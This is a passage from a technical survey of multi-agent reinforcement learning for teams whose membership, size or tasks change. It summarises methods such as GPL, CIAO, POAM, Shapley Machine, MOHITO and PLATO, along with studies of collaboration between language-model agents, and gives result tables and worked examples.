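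In the foraging task, teammates stayed for 15 to 25 steps and were away for 10 to 20. In Wolfpack, they stayed for 25 to 35 and were away for 15 to 25. In FortAttack, agents left when an opponent shot them and could come back after a delay of up to 80 steps. Each arriving agent got a random type, ranging from scripted rules, such as heading for the nearest object, to policies from other learning algorithms. One of the Wolfpack types moved at random.

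Teams had at most three agents during training, including the learner, and up to five in the tests. In FortAttack, these limits applied to each side. The table gives the average test returns over eight training runs.

| Method | Design | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-SPI | GPL, choosing better actions more often | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| GPL-Q | GPL, choosing the best action | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
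| GNN-AM | Graph network with predicted actions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| GNN | Graph network without predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| QL-AM | Fixed-length input plus predicted actions | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| QL | Fixed-length input | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| MADDPG | Joint training of a whole team, fixed-length input | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
| DGN | Joint training of a whole team, graph network | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

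The methods with a fixed-length input had space for five agents from the start, and −1 filled the space of any absent agent. For the last two rows, the experimenters trained a whole team together and then placed one of its members with unfamiliar teammates. These agents had done well with their training partners, but their low returns here show that such success is a poor guide to performance with unfamiliar ones.

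The two versions of GPL had the highest averages in every environment. In foraging, their margin over the plain graph network was small, and only GPL-SPI was significantly better than the single-agent baselines. The plain graph network did worse than the fixed-length method in Wolfpack, so using a graph network did not guarantee good results at new sizes. Adding predicted actions to the graph network's input helped in Wolfpack but hurt in foraging. GPL instead uses the predictions as weights in an average, and this calculation is valid for any number of teammates as long as the pairwise form holds.

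The FortAttack results in the table come from settings that favoured GPL. The experimenters found no settings under which the fixed-length method QL learned anything, so they chose ones that worked for GPL and used them for every method. The experiments also included no learner trained with five agents, so the table can be used to rank the methods but not to measure a transfer gap.

Rahman and colleagues attribute GPL's lead in FortAttack to learning from other agents' actions. When a teammate shoots an attacker, the pairwise network learns that this is valuable, and because all agents share the network, the learner comes to value shooting too. A learner without joint action values has to make the shot itself first, which rarely happens by chance against trained attackers. During training, the value GPL gave to a defender shooting an attacker within range correlated at 0.85 with the learner's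 return. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate. The explanation gets some further support from the value rising before GPL's shooting accuracy pulled ahead of the baselines.

### When the learner cannot see everyone

A learner with a limited view may not know how many teammates it has, because it cannot distinguish a teammate that is out of sight from one that has left. The 2023 paper adds to the formal model a set of possible observations for the learner and a rule that determines which one it receives. The paper treats whatever the teammates can see as part of their types.

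Rahman and colleagues combined GPL with three ways of estimating what the learner cannot see. An *autoencoder* compresses the history into one vector per teammate, a *variational autoencoder* produces a probability distribution over these vectors, and a *particle filter* represents the hidden information as a few specific guesses about who is present and what they are doing. Training used the full state, but during execution the learner had only its own observations. The tests used foraging and Wolfpack with a restricted view, and a navigation task in which two agents must reach two separate places at the same time. A learner that arrives alone is penalized, so it must guess whether an unseen teammate is about to reach the other place.

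The autoencoder versions did well in all three tasks during training. The particle versions did worst, with returns close to zero in the navigation task. In teams of up to five, no method was consistently best, but the two autoencoder versions did better than the others when the experimenters pooled the results for teams of three and five.

The particle filter was nevertheless the best at estimating which teammates were present, but this mattered least for returns, while accurate prediction of teammates' actions mattered most. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one recorded episode per environment. It does fit GPL's formula, in which an error in a teammate's predicted action directly distorts the learner's choice, whereas a teammate too far away to interact adds almost nothing to the comparison between actions.

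### A justification from cooperative game theory

GPL's sum of individual and pairwise terms was a practical choice without a theory behind it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, derived it from a model in which each agent has a preference for staying in the current team. An agent's preference is the sum of what it gets from each of the others. The team is stable if no group of its members could break away and make at least one of them better off and none worse off. If the two agents in every pair value each other equally, the team is stable when the sum of all preferences is as large as possible. Maximising that sum over time is a reinforcement learning problem, and its value function has the same form as GPL's.

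The theory adds two constraints, which the algorithm CIAO implements. Pairwise terms must be symmetric and cannot be negative, and an extra penalty in training ties the agents' individual terms together. The model can still represent collisions at the door without negative terms, because adding 2 to every entry in each pair's table removes the −2 without changing which action is best. One version of CIAO has a term for every pair, as in GPL. The other has terms only for pairs that include the learner, on the grounds that strangers who do not adapt have no relationship with each other.

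The proof does not cover steps in which an agent joins the team. The equation that defines the value of a joint action applies only when agents stay or leave, because a newcomer had no value at the previous step. Wang and colleagues still include the steps with newcomers in training, since arrivals are rare. When they filtered those steps out as a check, CIAO performed about the same in teams of up to five.

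CIAO, like GPL, was trained with at most three agents. It was tested on Wolfpack and foraging with up to five and up to nine agents. The version with all pairs had higher returns than GPL in most of these tests. The version with only the learner's pairs tended to do better in smaller teams and worse in larger ones, perhaps because the learner increasingly affects some teammates through others as the team grows. The comparison used five training runs per method and, like the one for GPL, included no learner trained at the larger sizes.

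### Familiar strangers

The larger teams in the 2021 tests consisted of the same types of teammate as in training, so the learner met new numbers and combinations of teammates but no new kinds of behaviour. The test was still demanding, because the types differed enough that a simple learner trained on all of them did not do as well as possible with each one.

For tests in 2023, Rahman and colleagues trained eight new types of teammate with the PPO algorithm and added them to the existing pool. In foraging, the autoencoder versions of GPL scored 0.76 and 0.80, while two single-agent methods, PPO and DVRL, dropped to 0.03 and 0.07 after keeping up in the earlier tests. Plain GPL, which has no special treatment of hidden information, scored 0.77, so modelling teammates seems to account for most of the advantage in that task. The margins were smaller in Wolfpack, where the autoencoder versions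 scored 23.3 and 23.8 and PPO scored 18.4. In the CIAO experiments, where the test and training types had at most one in common, CIAO did better than GPL overall, and the version with only the learner's pairs did best.

More recent work criticises the fixed training set. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual procedure creates the training partners before the learner, without regard to what the learner still needs to practise. Their algorithm alternates between improving the learner and generating teammates that expose its weaknesses, and it substantially outperformed the baselines with unseen teammates in foraging and the cooking game Overcooked. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) similarly argues that populations of training partners tend to suit one task and leave the learner little ability to adapt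 to partners it has not seen. Both papers concern who the teammates are, and a wider range of partners would not supply the three-agent term that the one-bit game needs.

Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, move further from GPL. They argue that data-driven methods need large datasets and are hard to revise when circumstances change, and that collaboration gets harder as agents are added. GPL, for example, needed 6.4 million steps of experience for each of the grid tasks and 16 million for FortAttack. In their system, which they tested in a simulated household, each agent combines logical reasoning from prior knowledge of the task with quickly learned models of the other agents and goals predicted by a foundation model.

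The assumption that teammates' policies are fixed has had less scrutiny. GPL updates its type vector with every observation, so it might adapt to a teammate that gradually changes its behaviour, but the experiments did not include such a teammate. A teammate that responds to the learner is a harder case. At the door, a robot that sees the learner go every time may start to wait, and then its probability of going depends on the learner's policy. GPL's average does not account for this dependence. In 2023 Rahman and colleagues named teammates that learn and larger groups as open problems.

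The evidence covers teams of up to nine agents. The number of pairs that affect the learner's choice grows from two in a team of three to eight in a team of nine, so the calculation would still be fast with a hundred agents. It is unclear, though, whether terms fitted to two or three agents at a time would still add up correctly in larger teams. The method is more likely to work when teams shrink, because the learner has already seen departures and smaller teams in training. All these results concern a single learner. *Shapley Machine* (2025) extends the cooperative game theory approach to teams in which the designer controls several agents and their number varies.

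## Several learned agents among unfamiliar teammates

Graph-based Policy Learning trains a single agent to work with unfamiliar teammates, but a company that sends robots to a shared site will often send several. Wang and colleagues give the example of a warehouse staffed by robots from companies A and B, with a box that takes three robots to lift. The lifting team may include one, two or three of A's robots, and A wants them to work well in every case. Wang and colleagues call this problem *N-agent ad hoc teamwork*.

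### Between a lone learner and a whole team

In this problem M is the size of the team, and N counts only its *controlled* agents, whose policies the learning algorithm sets. The other M − N are *uncontrolled* agents, or outsiders. Each episode begins with a draw. A *team sampling procedure* X picks N, which is at least 1, then draws N agents from the controlled set C and M − N from the set of outsiders U. All agents share one reward, and the outsiders do not work against the controlled agents. The algorithm looks for network weights θ that give the highest expected return over all these draws:

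max<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>team ∼ X(U, C(θ))</sub> [Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>].

Earlier sections covered the two extremes of this problem. It is ordinary ad hoc teamwork when N is always 1, and the usual cooperative training, in which one algorithm controls every agent, when there are no unfamiliar teammates.

In the experiments, the team size M is constant for each task even when N varies. The team is drawn only at the start of an episode, so no agent joins or leaves partway through. A change in N is therefore more like replacing a familiar agent with an unfamiliar one than adding an agent to the team.

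### Two copies of a good policy

Training one good ad hoc agent and copying it as often as needed can fail. Wang and colleagues explain why with the one-bit game, which the team wins if exactly one agent picks 1. For example, a team of three might have outsiders who each pick 1 with probability 1/3.

With one controlled agent, this is the borderline case from the earlier example of a newcomer joining two others. The agent wins with probability 4/9 whether it picks 1 or 0, so its chance of winning does not depend on the probability q that it picks 1, and training does not favor any value of q.

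Now let two copies of this agent play with one outsider. Their chance of winning is

2q(1 − q) × 2/3 + (1 − q)<sup>2</sup> × 1/3 = (1 − q)(1/3 + q),

which peaks at q = 1/3 with the value 4/9. But a lone learner might equally have settled on q = 1, and then the two copies never win. Two agents with different roles do better. If one always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the team wins whenever the outsider picks 0, which is two thirds of the time.

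The tie at 4/9 depends on the outsiders picking 1 with probability exactly 1/3, but copying fails at other probabilities too. If outsiders pick 1 with probability 0.2, a lone learner does best by always picking 1, and copying that choice is disastrous.

| Controlled agents in a team of three | Outsiders pick 1 with probability 1/3 | Outsiders pick 1 with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One, playing its best | 0.444 (any policy) | 0.640 (always 1) |
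| Two copies of that agent | Between 0 and 0.444 | 0 |
| Two copies, with the best shared probability | 0.444 | 0.457 |
| Two agents, one always 0 and one always 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 |

Wang and colleagues also ran the game with trained networks, using 25 rounds per episode and a reward of 3 per win. With one controlled agent, the best possible return is 33.3, and both a network trained for that case and one trained with varying N reached it. With two controlled agents, the best possible return is 50. The network trained with varying N earned 48.9, while two copies of the network trained for one agent earned 22.5, winning 30% of the rounds. That is below the 4/9 that copies can reach, and about what one would expect if each training run had settled on an arbitrary q, since the average of (1 − q)(1/3 + q) over all q from 0 to 1 is one third.

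Each agent in this experiment could observe its own index, so copies of one network could take different roles. The learner that trained alone never had a copy of itself to divide roles with.

### Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling

Wang and colleagues' method, Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling (POAM), trains the controlled agents together, with one shared set of weights, alongside teammates it does not control. It combines a model of the team with a policy that uses that model.

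The team model is an *encoder* followed by two *decoders*. The encoder is a recurrent network that compresses an agent's own past observations and actions into a fixed-length *team vector*. From this vector, one decoder is trained to reconstruct what every other agent is observing at that moment, and the other to predict the probabilities of their actions. Training penalises the squared error of the first decoder and the negative log-probability that the second gave to the actions taken. The predictions can be good only if the vector holds useful information about the teammates.

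The decoders need the other agents' true observations and actions, which are available only in training. During execution, an agent needs only the encoder, which runs on the agent's own history. All teammates share decoder weights, so the size of the prediction target does not grow with the team.

The policy and the critic, which estimates future return, both take the agent's observation and the team vector as inputs. Each agent learns from its own experience using independent PPO, a version of PPO without a centralised critic, so changing N does not change the shape of any network.

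POAM uses outsiders' data to train the critic but not the policy. At the start of training, the outsiders are usually more competent than the learners, so their data helps the critic learn the value of good play. PPO's policy update compares the new probability of an action with the probability the learner gave it when it acted. An outsider's action came from another policy, so this comparison would be wrong. In the two tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it, training the critic on outsiders' data significantly improved performance, both for POAM and for a version without the team model.

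### Predators and marines

The experiments used five tasks. One is the pursuit task described earlier, set in a two-dimensional simulation called the particle environment. The three predators earn a reward of 1 for each step in which at least two of them touch the prey. The other four tasks come from StarCraft II, where a team fights units controlled by the game: five marines against six, eight against nine, ten against eleven, and three Stalkers against five Zealots.

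To get unfamiliar teammates, Wang and colleagues trained whole teams with five standard algorithms. These teams developed different habits, and their agents often failed when mixed. In the five-marine task, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.8 with each other but averaged 9.8 with agents trained with the other algorithms. With ten marines, the scores were 19.9 and 17.1, so there was much less need to adapt to unfamiliar teammates.

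The table below compares two simple ways of preparing for strangers. The first is to train a team in the usual way and rely on its members to cope. QMIX had the highest average of the five standard algorithms in every task. The second is to apply the shortcut from the one-bit game by training POAM for N = 1 and then copying it. Each score with strangers is an average over every number of controlled agents from 1 to M − 1.

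| Task | Team size M | QMIX agents with strangers | Copied lone learner with strangers | Team made up only of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 3 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | 3 | 13.8 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| 5 marines v 6 | 5 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 8 marines v 9 | 8 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| 10 marines v 11 | 10 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 12.2 |

Copying did clearly better than QMIX in the two teams of three, tied with it in the five-marine task and did worse in the two largest teams, although the QMIX agents had never practised with strangers. In the tasks with eight and ten marines, a team made up only of copies did worst of all. A learner that trained among nine outsiders has never practised with nine copies of itself, so this is the one-bit problem on a larger scale. The comparison between columns is slightly uneven, because the copied learner also met QMIX agents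 as strangers, while QMIX's average leaves out those pairings.

POAM trained with varying N matched the copied lone learner at N = 1 and beat it at every larger N. It finished ahead of all the baselines in the teams of three and the five-marine task. With eight and ten marines, the version without the team model eventually reached about the same return. This does not surprise Wang and colleagues, since the team vector comes from the agent's own observations and adds no new information. The vector mostly speeds up learning.

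Two kinds of test used outsiders not seen in training. In the first, the outsiders came from the same five algorithms but from training runs with different random seeds. POAM and the version without the team model both did worse than with familiar outsiders. POAM's return was significantly higher than the other version's in the same three tasks as before, and slightly higher in the other two. In the second, training used outsiders from three of the algorithms and testing used outsiders from the other two. POAM was again generally better.

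None of these tests changes the team size. The StarCraft observations and actions have a different length in each task, so a network trained with five marines could not run with eight. The results are good evidence that a policy can handle between one and M − 1 unfamiliar teammates in a team of known size, but they don't show what happens when M also changes. Wang and colleagues also studied only controlled agents of one kind that cannot communicate, and they warn that full parameter sharing may fail where agents need very different roles.

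### Dividing the credit

POAM gives every controlled agent the whole team's reward, so an idle marine gets the same signal as the one that won the fight. *Shapley Machine* keeps POAM's networks but changes how the reward is divided, borrowing the *Shapley value* from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a joint payoff that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the whole payoff (efficiency), agents that contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each (additivity), and an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Without the last condition, an equal split would also qualify. If two robots can lift a box worth 6 only together, and a third adds nothing, the three robots' Shapley values are 3, 3 and 0.

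Calculating these values directly would mean evaluating every possible group of agents. *Shapley Machine* instead builds the first three conditions into training. For efficiency, it replaces the team reward R<sub>t</sub> with an individual reward for agent i:

R<sub>t,i</sub> = R<sub>t</sub> − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> (V<sub>j</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) − γV<sub>j</sub>(s<sub>t+1</sub>)).

V<sub>j</sub> is the critic's estimate of agent j's share of the return, so each bracket is the reward that j's estimates imply it has just earned. If the team earns 5 and the others' brackets come to 2 and 1, agent i is credited with 2. These estimates are poor early in training, so the algorithm multiplies the correction by a factor below 1. A further penalty pushes the sum of the agents' values towards the team's value. Symmetry needs no change, on the argument that agents of the same type with the same teammates would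 compute the same team vector and therefore the same value.

Additivity makes the returns used to train the critic in *Shapley Machine* depend on team size. A critic learns from *n-step returns*, each of which adds n actual rewards to the critic's own estimate of the rewards that follow. POAM averages these returns up to the end of the episode, while *Shapley Machine* stops after 2<sup>M</sup> − 1 steps, the number of possible non-empty groups in a team of M agents. This limit is 7 steps for a team of three and 31 for a team of five.

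The link between groups of agents and time steps is an assumption, supported by the analogy that larger groups and longer returns both need more samples to evaluate. Read literally, the assumption also pairs one return with each group size, which would give three returns for a team of three, not seven. The proof that the algorithm learns Shapley values takes this pairing for granted and relies only on the first three conditions. The assumption has some experimental support as a rule for choosing m. Seven steps was the best setting tried for the three predators, but in the five-marine task 20 steps did as well as 31. For eight and ten marines the formula gives 255 and 1,023 steps, so the experiments used the episode length instead, much as POAM does.

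Over five training runs per task, *Shapley Machine* beat POAM on both three-agent tasks and the five-marine task, and matched it with eight and ten marines. It learned faster, and its critic made smaller errors throughout. The gains from the team model and from dividing the credit therefore both appear in teams of three to five and fade in teams of eight and ten. Unfamiliar teammates already cooperate fairly well on the ten-marine task, which leaves little room for improvement, but there was more room with eight marines.

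### Language-model agents: from one to two

An agent built on a large language model receives its task and its teammates' messages as text, so a new teammate does not change the shape of its input. It usually has not been trained for a particular team size either. The first cause of failure therefore does not apply, but changing the number of agents can still affect performance.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested the change from one agent to two. The task is to find a path through a 6 × 6 maze. Each of two agents gets a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents talk freely for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move. The score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that they cover, and it is negative if they end up farther away than they started.

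One baseline is a single agent with the full map, and another is a single agent with both half-maps. The second separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with someone else. About half of the 32 models solved nearly all the mazes alone with the full map, and about a third did markedly worse with two half-maps. Nearly every model scored lower when working with a copy of itself, and the drop was especially large for small models distilled from larger ones.

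Many failures occurred because the agents lacked shared conventions. In one dialogue, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as (row, column), and its copy read them as (column, row). Neither noticed at first because the start and goal lay on the diagonal, where row and column are equal. This is a milder form of the problem POAM's outsiders had, but unlike them, language-model agents can resolve it by talking.

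The order of speaking also matters. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. Davidson and colleagues also replaced one partner in the middle of the dialogue, keeping the number of agents at two. When o3 opened and a copy of the weaker model then took its place, o3's single message, which fixed the coordinates and the starting point, was enough to raise the result substantially. In the reverse test, o3 took over from a weak model partway through, and it helped less the longer the two weak models had been talking. Davidson and colleagues suggest that o3 copied the loose style it found in the conversation. A capable newcomer may therefore help less than its solo ability suggests if the team already has bad conventions.

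These models date from 2025. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering tended to collaborate better, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

### Joining a team partway through

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration*, tested adding an agent to a team during a task. Simulated robots had to find misplaced objects in a house and put them where they belong. Teams of three, four or five robots with different abilities started work, and one more joined at step 0, 50 or 100. The newcomer, which ran on GPT-4, listed several possible subtasks, ranked them, told the team its first choice and used the replies to decide whether to go ahead. Its teammates kept their own policies, which were hand-written rules, a network trained by imitation, or a language model.

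The table shows the percentage of 1,350 tasks in which the team put away every object.

| Original team | No newcomer | Joins at step 0 | Joins at step 50 | Joins at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 15.3 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Trained network | 13.5 | 18.1 | 17.7 | 17.2 |
| Language model | 21.1 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 25.0 |

The newcomer helped every kind of team, and a later arrival reduced the benefit only a little. Some reduction is unavoidable because a robot that joins at step 100 has less time to help. Simply adding a robot did not produce the gain. A newcomer that acted at random left the language-model team's success rate at 21.1% and raised the total number of actions by about a fifth. With a newcomer using PLASTIC, an older ad hoc teamwork method trained on a few predefined teams, the success rate was only 21.5%. Some of the benefit came from talking to the team.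 When the newcomer joined at step 0 but did not check its plan against its teammates' replies, the success rate fell from 26.3% to 23.6%.

The setting is easier than the one for GPL or POAM in that teammates answer the newcomer's messages and tell it what they can do. It covers only one arrival per task and no departures. Liu and colleagues did not compare the enlarged team with one planned for its new size from the start, so they showed a gain from joining but did not measure the transfer gap. Dodampegama and Sridharan also varied team size, from two to four, by teaming one human with one to three artificial agents. An agent in their design starts with a learned model of each teammate's behaviour and revises that model as it watches the teammate.

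### How many agents are enough

Adding agents usually adds computing power, which can make teams look better than they are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total budget, tools and instructions. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation on six benchmarks. In *independent* teams, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers. *Centralised* teams have a coordinator that hands out work and checks it, *decentralised* teams debate, and *hybrid* teams have a coordinator and also debate.

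On average the teams scored 0.3% lower than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 0.631 against 0.349 for one agent, a gain of 80.8%. In Plancraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. One agent can look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the object in three turns. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only crafting needed its own agent. Financial research divides naturally, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news.

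Most of these teams had no more than four agents. In a separate test with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier in decentralised teams and gained little beyond five agents in centralised ones. The best number of agents therefore depended on the model and the team's structure.

Kim and colleagues explain the limit by the cost of talking. They fitted the total number of turns to the number of agents n and found

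turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>.

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), which was the average in these experiments, six agents would have about 70 tokens per turn and ten about 31. A single agent took 7.2 turns, so it had over 600 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents, but in their own test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance improved up to seven. The formula comes from averages over different forms of organisation in small teams, so its predictions for six and ten agents are extrapolations.

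They also report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent already solves more than about 45% of a task. This rule predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 later combinations of model and benchmark, but its statistical support is weaker than that suggests. In the regression, the term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The term for the single agent's score alone remains significant, but it does not involve the number of agents. If the rule holds, stronger models should gain less from teammates on these benchmarks, because they solve more of the tasks alone.

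Token use in teams that build web applications has a similar turning point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the number of tokens used per agent falls until the team has around eight agents, then rises. Total token use keeps growing past that size. A team of eight need not use the fewest tokens overall or produce the best application.

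## Open agent systems: agents and tasks that come and go

In 2016, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied planning in open systems using the example of firefighting crews. A crew that runs out of water or chemicals leaves to refill, perhaps without telling anyone, and comes back later. In Liu and colleagues' household teams, a robot that joined could announce itself and its teammates answered. Firefighting crews may have no such channel, so they have to infer who is present from how the fire changes. A planning agent calculates what to do from a model of its environment that it has at the start, whereas the methods in the earlier sections learn by trial and error.

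### Working out who is still there

The planner is a single crew that keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state of the fires and of its teammates' suppressant, and updates it after each observation. It predicts its teammates' actions from a hierarchy of models, in which a level-0 teammate acts at random, a level-1 teammate responds as well as it can to level-0 teammates, and so on up to a chosen level.

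This model keeps absent teammates in the list of agents and gives each teammate an extra action, "no op", which means doing nothing. When the planner infers that a teammate's suppressant has run out, it predicts "no op" for that teammate instead of an action from the stack. The rules for how fires respond to joint actions can stay the same if they already cover a teammate who does nothing. However, the planner cannot distinguish a teammate who has left from one who has stayed and chosen to wait.

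An example with invented numbers shows the inference. Crew A is fighting a large fire and is 90% sure that crew B is helping. With both crews, the fire shrinks in a given step with probability 0.8, and with A alone it shrinks with probability 0.1. The fire does not shrink. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is there falls to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.67.

After a second step without progress, A's estimate of the probability p that B is present falls to 0.31, assuming no agent has come or gone in the meantime. Suppose A could instead fight a small fire that it can shrink alone with probability 0.5. The large fire shrinks with probability 0.1 + 0.7p, so it is the better choice only when p is above 0.57. A therefore stays after the first failure and moves on after the second, having wasted two steps if B had already gone.

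Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this *post hoc* reasoning, because the planner adjusts only after its observations differ from its prediction. With several teammates, it may detect that someone has left but not who. The second version tries to predict departures. It counts how often each suppressant level follows another under each joint action, and uses these frequencies to estimate when a teammate will run out of suppressant. The counts could grow without limit, so the researchers cap them and prove that the resulting loss in expected reward is bounded.

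With N agents and l levels, one planner solves (N − 1)l models of its teammates, which is eight for five crews and two levels. If every crew plans, the total grows with N<sup>2</sup>l. That growth is modest, but each model has to average over the joint actions of the other agents, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The predictive version also needs a separate count for each joint action. If each crew has three actions, modeling one teammate with three suppressant levels takes 81 counts for two crews and 2,187 for five.

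Two properties of the problem can reduce this computation. A planner can ignore crews that share no fire with it. The outcome may also depend only on how many crews fight a fire, not which ones. Ten crews with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions but only 66 ways to divide among the three actions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left this second simplification to later work and suggested that it could help planning scale to more than 1,000 agents.

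Their experiments had two to five crews and three fires, with 30 runs of 100 steps per configuration. In the largest configuration, the predictive planners earned a reward of 103.7, compared with 87.5 for the post hoc planners and 56.0 for crews that picked a fire at random whenever they had suppressant. Average fire intensity, on a scale from 0 (no fire) to 4 (burned out), was 1.03, 1.22 and 1.68 respectively. The predictive planners held back suppressant 28 times as often as the post hoc planners. Holding it back let them contribute when a partner came back. With two crews, the difference in reward between the two kinds of planner was small and not statistically significant.

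These results suggest that predicting absences works better than reacting to them. The paper also claims an improvement over earlier methods that ignore openness, but it compared its method only with random action, the simple rule and doing nothing. It did not test a planner that assumes everyone is always present, so it does not show how much accounting for absences helps at all.

### Three changes to one decision

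Changes in agents, tasks and capabilities affect the decision problem differently. Suppose three crews can each reach the same two fires. Each crew can fight the first fire, fight the second, or wait, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint actions.

| Change | Actions for each crew | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 3 | 27 |
| A fourth crew arrives | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 81 |
| A third fire starts | 4, 4, 4 | 64 |
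| One crew's range shrinks to one fire | 3, 3, 2 | 18 |

When a crew arrives, the other crews have the same actions as before, but the results of those actions change. For example, a fire that needs four crews becomes worth fighting when the fourth arrives. When a fire starts, every crew within range gets a new action. A change in a crew's capability may remove an action, as in the last row, or change only what an action achieves, as when damaged equipment halves the crew's effect on a fire.

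An ordinary policy network has one output per action, so a network with outputs for "first fire", "second fire" and "wait" cannot choose a third fire if one appears. Designers can add spare outputs and block the unused ones, but this sets a maximum number of fires. The network also has to learn what to do with a fire in each position in the list of fires, even though the position has no meaning.

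In *PLATO*, Saleh Abadi and colleagues describe the arrival and departure of agents and tasks with a function that builds a new game at each step from the agents and tasks currently present. For example, a new fire x adds "suppress x" to each agent's actions, and an agent's departure removes its part of the state and its rewards. The agents' choices can cause these changes, since a fire that nobody fights may spread and create new tasks. Other changes happen whatever the agents do, such as a lightning strike that creates a new task.

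### MOHITO: scoring agents, tasks and actions together

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Open Systems* (Anil, 2024) introduced MOHITO, a learning method for tasks that appear and disappear. The main example is ridesharing, where drivers accept, pick up and drop off passengers who appear during the episode. MOHITO represents the situation as a *hypergraph*, a graph whose edges can join more than two nodes. Each edge joins an agent, a task and an action, such as driver 2, passenger 5 and "accept". A new passenger adds a node and new edges, and a passenger's node is removed after drop-off.

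A graph neural network processes the driver's graph and selects one of the actions currently in it, so the number of possible choices changes with the number of passengers. During training, a centralised critic uses a graph of the whole state.

Anil trained setups with two, three and four drivers and three times as many passengers as drivers, then tested the policies at three rates of passenger arrival. MOHITO earned on average 29.78% more than two fixed rules, "first come, first served" and "nearest passenger first". The drivers learned to carry several passengers at once when their routes overlapped. MOHITO earned marginally more than another learning method, which Anil had adapted to changing tasks. In some training runs, some agents never settled on a good policy.

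*MOHITO*, a later paper by Anil, Doshi and colleagues (2025), tests the method in two settings where the tasks change. Its formal model, the *task-open Markov game*, lets the tasks change but keeps the set of agents fixed. A hypergraph could also represent agents that come and go, but the experiments did not test this.

### PLATO: pointing at a task

*PLATO* addresses changes in agents and tasks together. Its design comes from *pointer networks*, which select an item from their current input instead of from a fixed list of outputs. Each agent's observation becomes two tables, one with a row per agent and one with a row per fire. The policy then chooses an action in four steps:

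1. It calculates the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each column in the agent table. A network turns these statistics into a vector q, the *query*, whose length is the same for any number of agents.
2. Another network turns each fire's row into a vector k<sub>x</sub>, the *key*. Waiting has a key of its own.
3. The policy gives each key a score, u<sub>x</sub> = v · tanh(W<sub>K</sub>k<sub>x</sub> + W<sub>q</sub>q), where v, W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>q</sub> are learned weights.
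4. It converts the scores into probabilities in proportion to e<sup>u<sub>x</sub></sup>, and the agent draws its action from them.

Suppose two fires have scores 1 and 0, and waiting has score 0. The agent chooses them with probabilities 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If a third fire appears with score 2, its probability is 0.61 and the others drop to 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. No weights change, and the first fire remains 2.7 times as likely as the second. Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that this ratio does not depend on which other fires are present.

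That property keeps the policy stable but can also limit it. If a new fire is likely to draw teammates away, a fire that needs two crews becomes less attractive than one that needs a single crew. PLATO cannot change its preference between those two fires until the new fire's effect shows up in their features or the agents' features.

The query's four statistics do not include the number of agents, a limitation that matters more for changes in N. A team with one full and one empty tank has the same mean, variance, minimum and maximum tank level as a team with two full and two empty tanks. The crews' positions will usually differ, which gives the network some indirect evidence of team size. The paper's appendix describes a different query, a weighted average of the agents' features, which also leaves out the count.

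PLATO trains one shared policy with MAPPO. Its critic is a graph network in which an edge links each agent to each task it can act on, so the critic, like the policy, can handle any number of agents and tasks. The computation per training step grows with N<sup>2</sup> plus N times the number of tasks, where N is the number of agents.

The tests used a wildfire simulation in which crews stay in fixed places and leave temporarily when they run out of suppressant. Putting out a fire of size s earns a reward of 2<sup>s</sup>, and letting it burn out brings a penalty of the same size. The table gives average returns over 150 episodes. In "spread", fires can ignite their neighbours. "Spread and lightning" adds random ignitions and makes refilling less reliable. The last column is a zero-shot test on a new grid. DICG and DGN are graph methods that pad their inputs to a fixed size.

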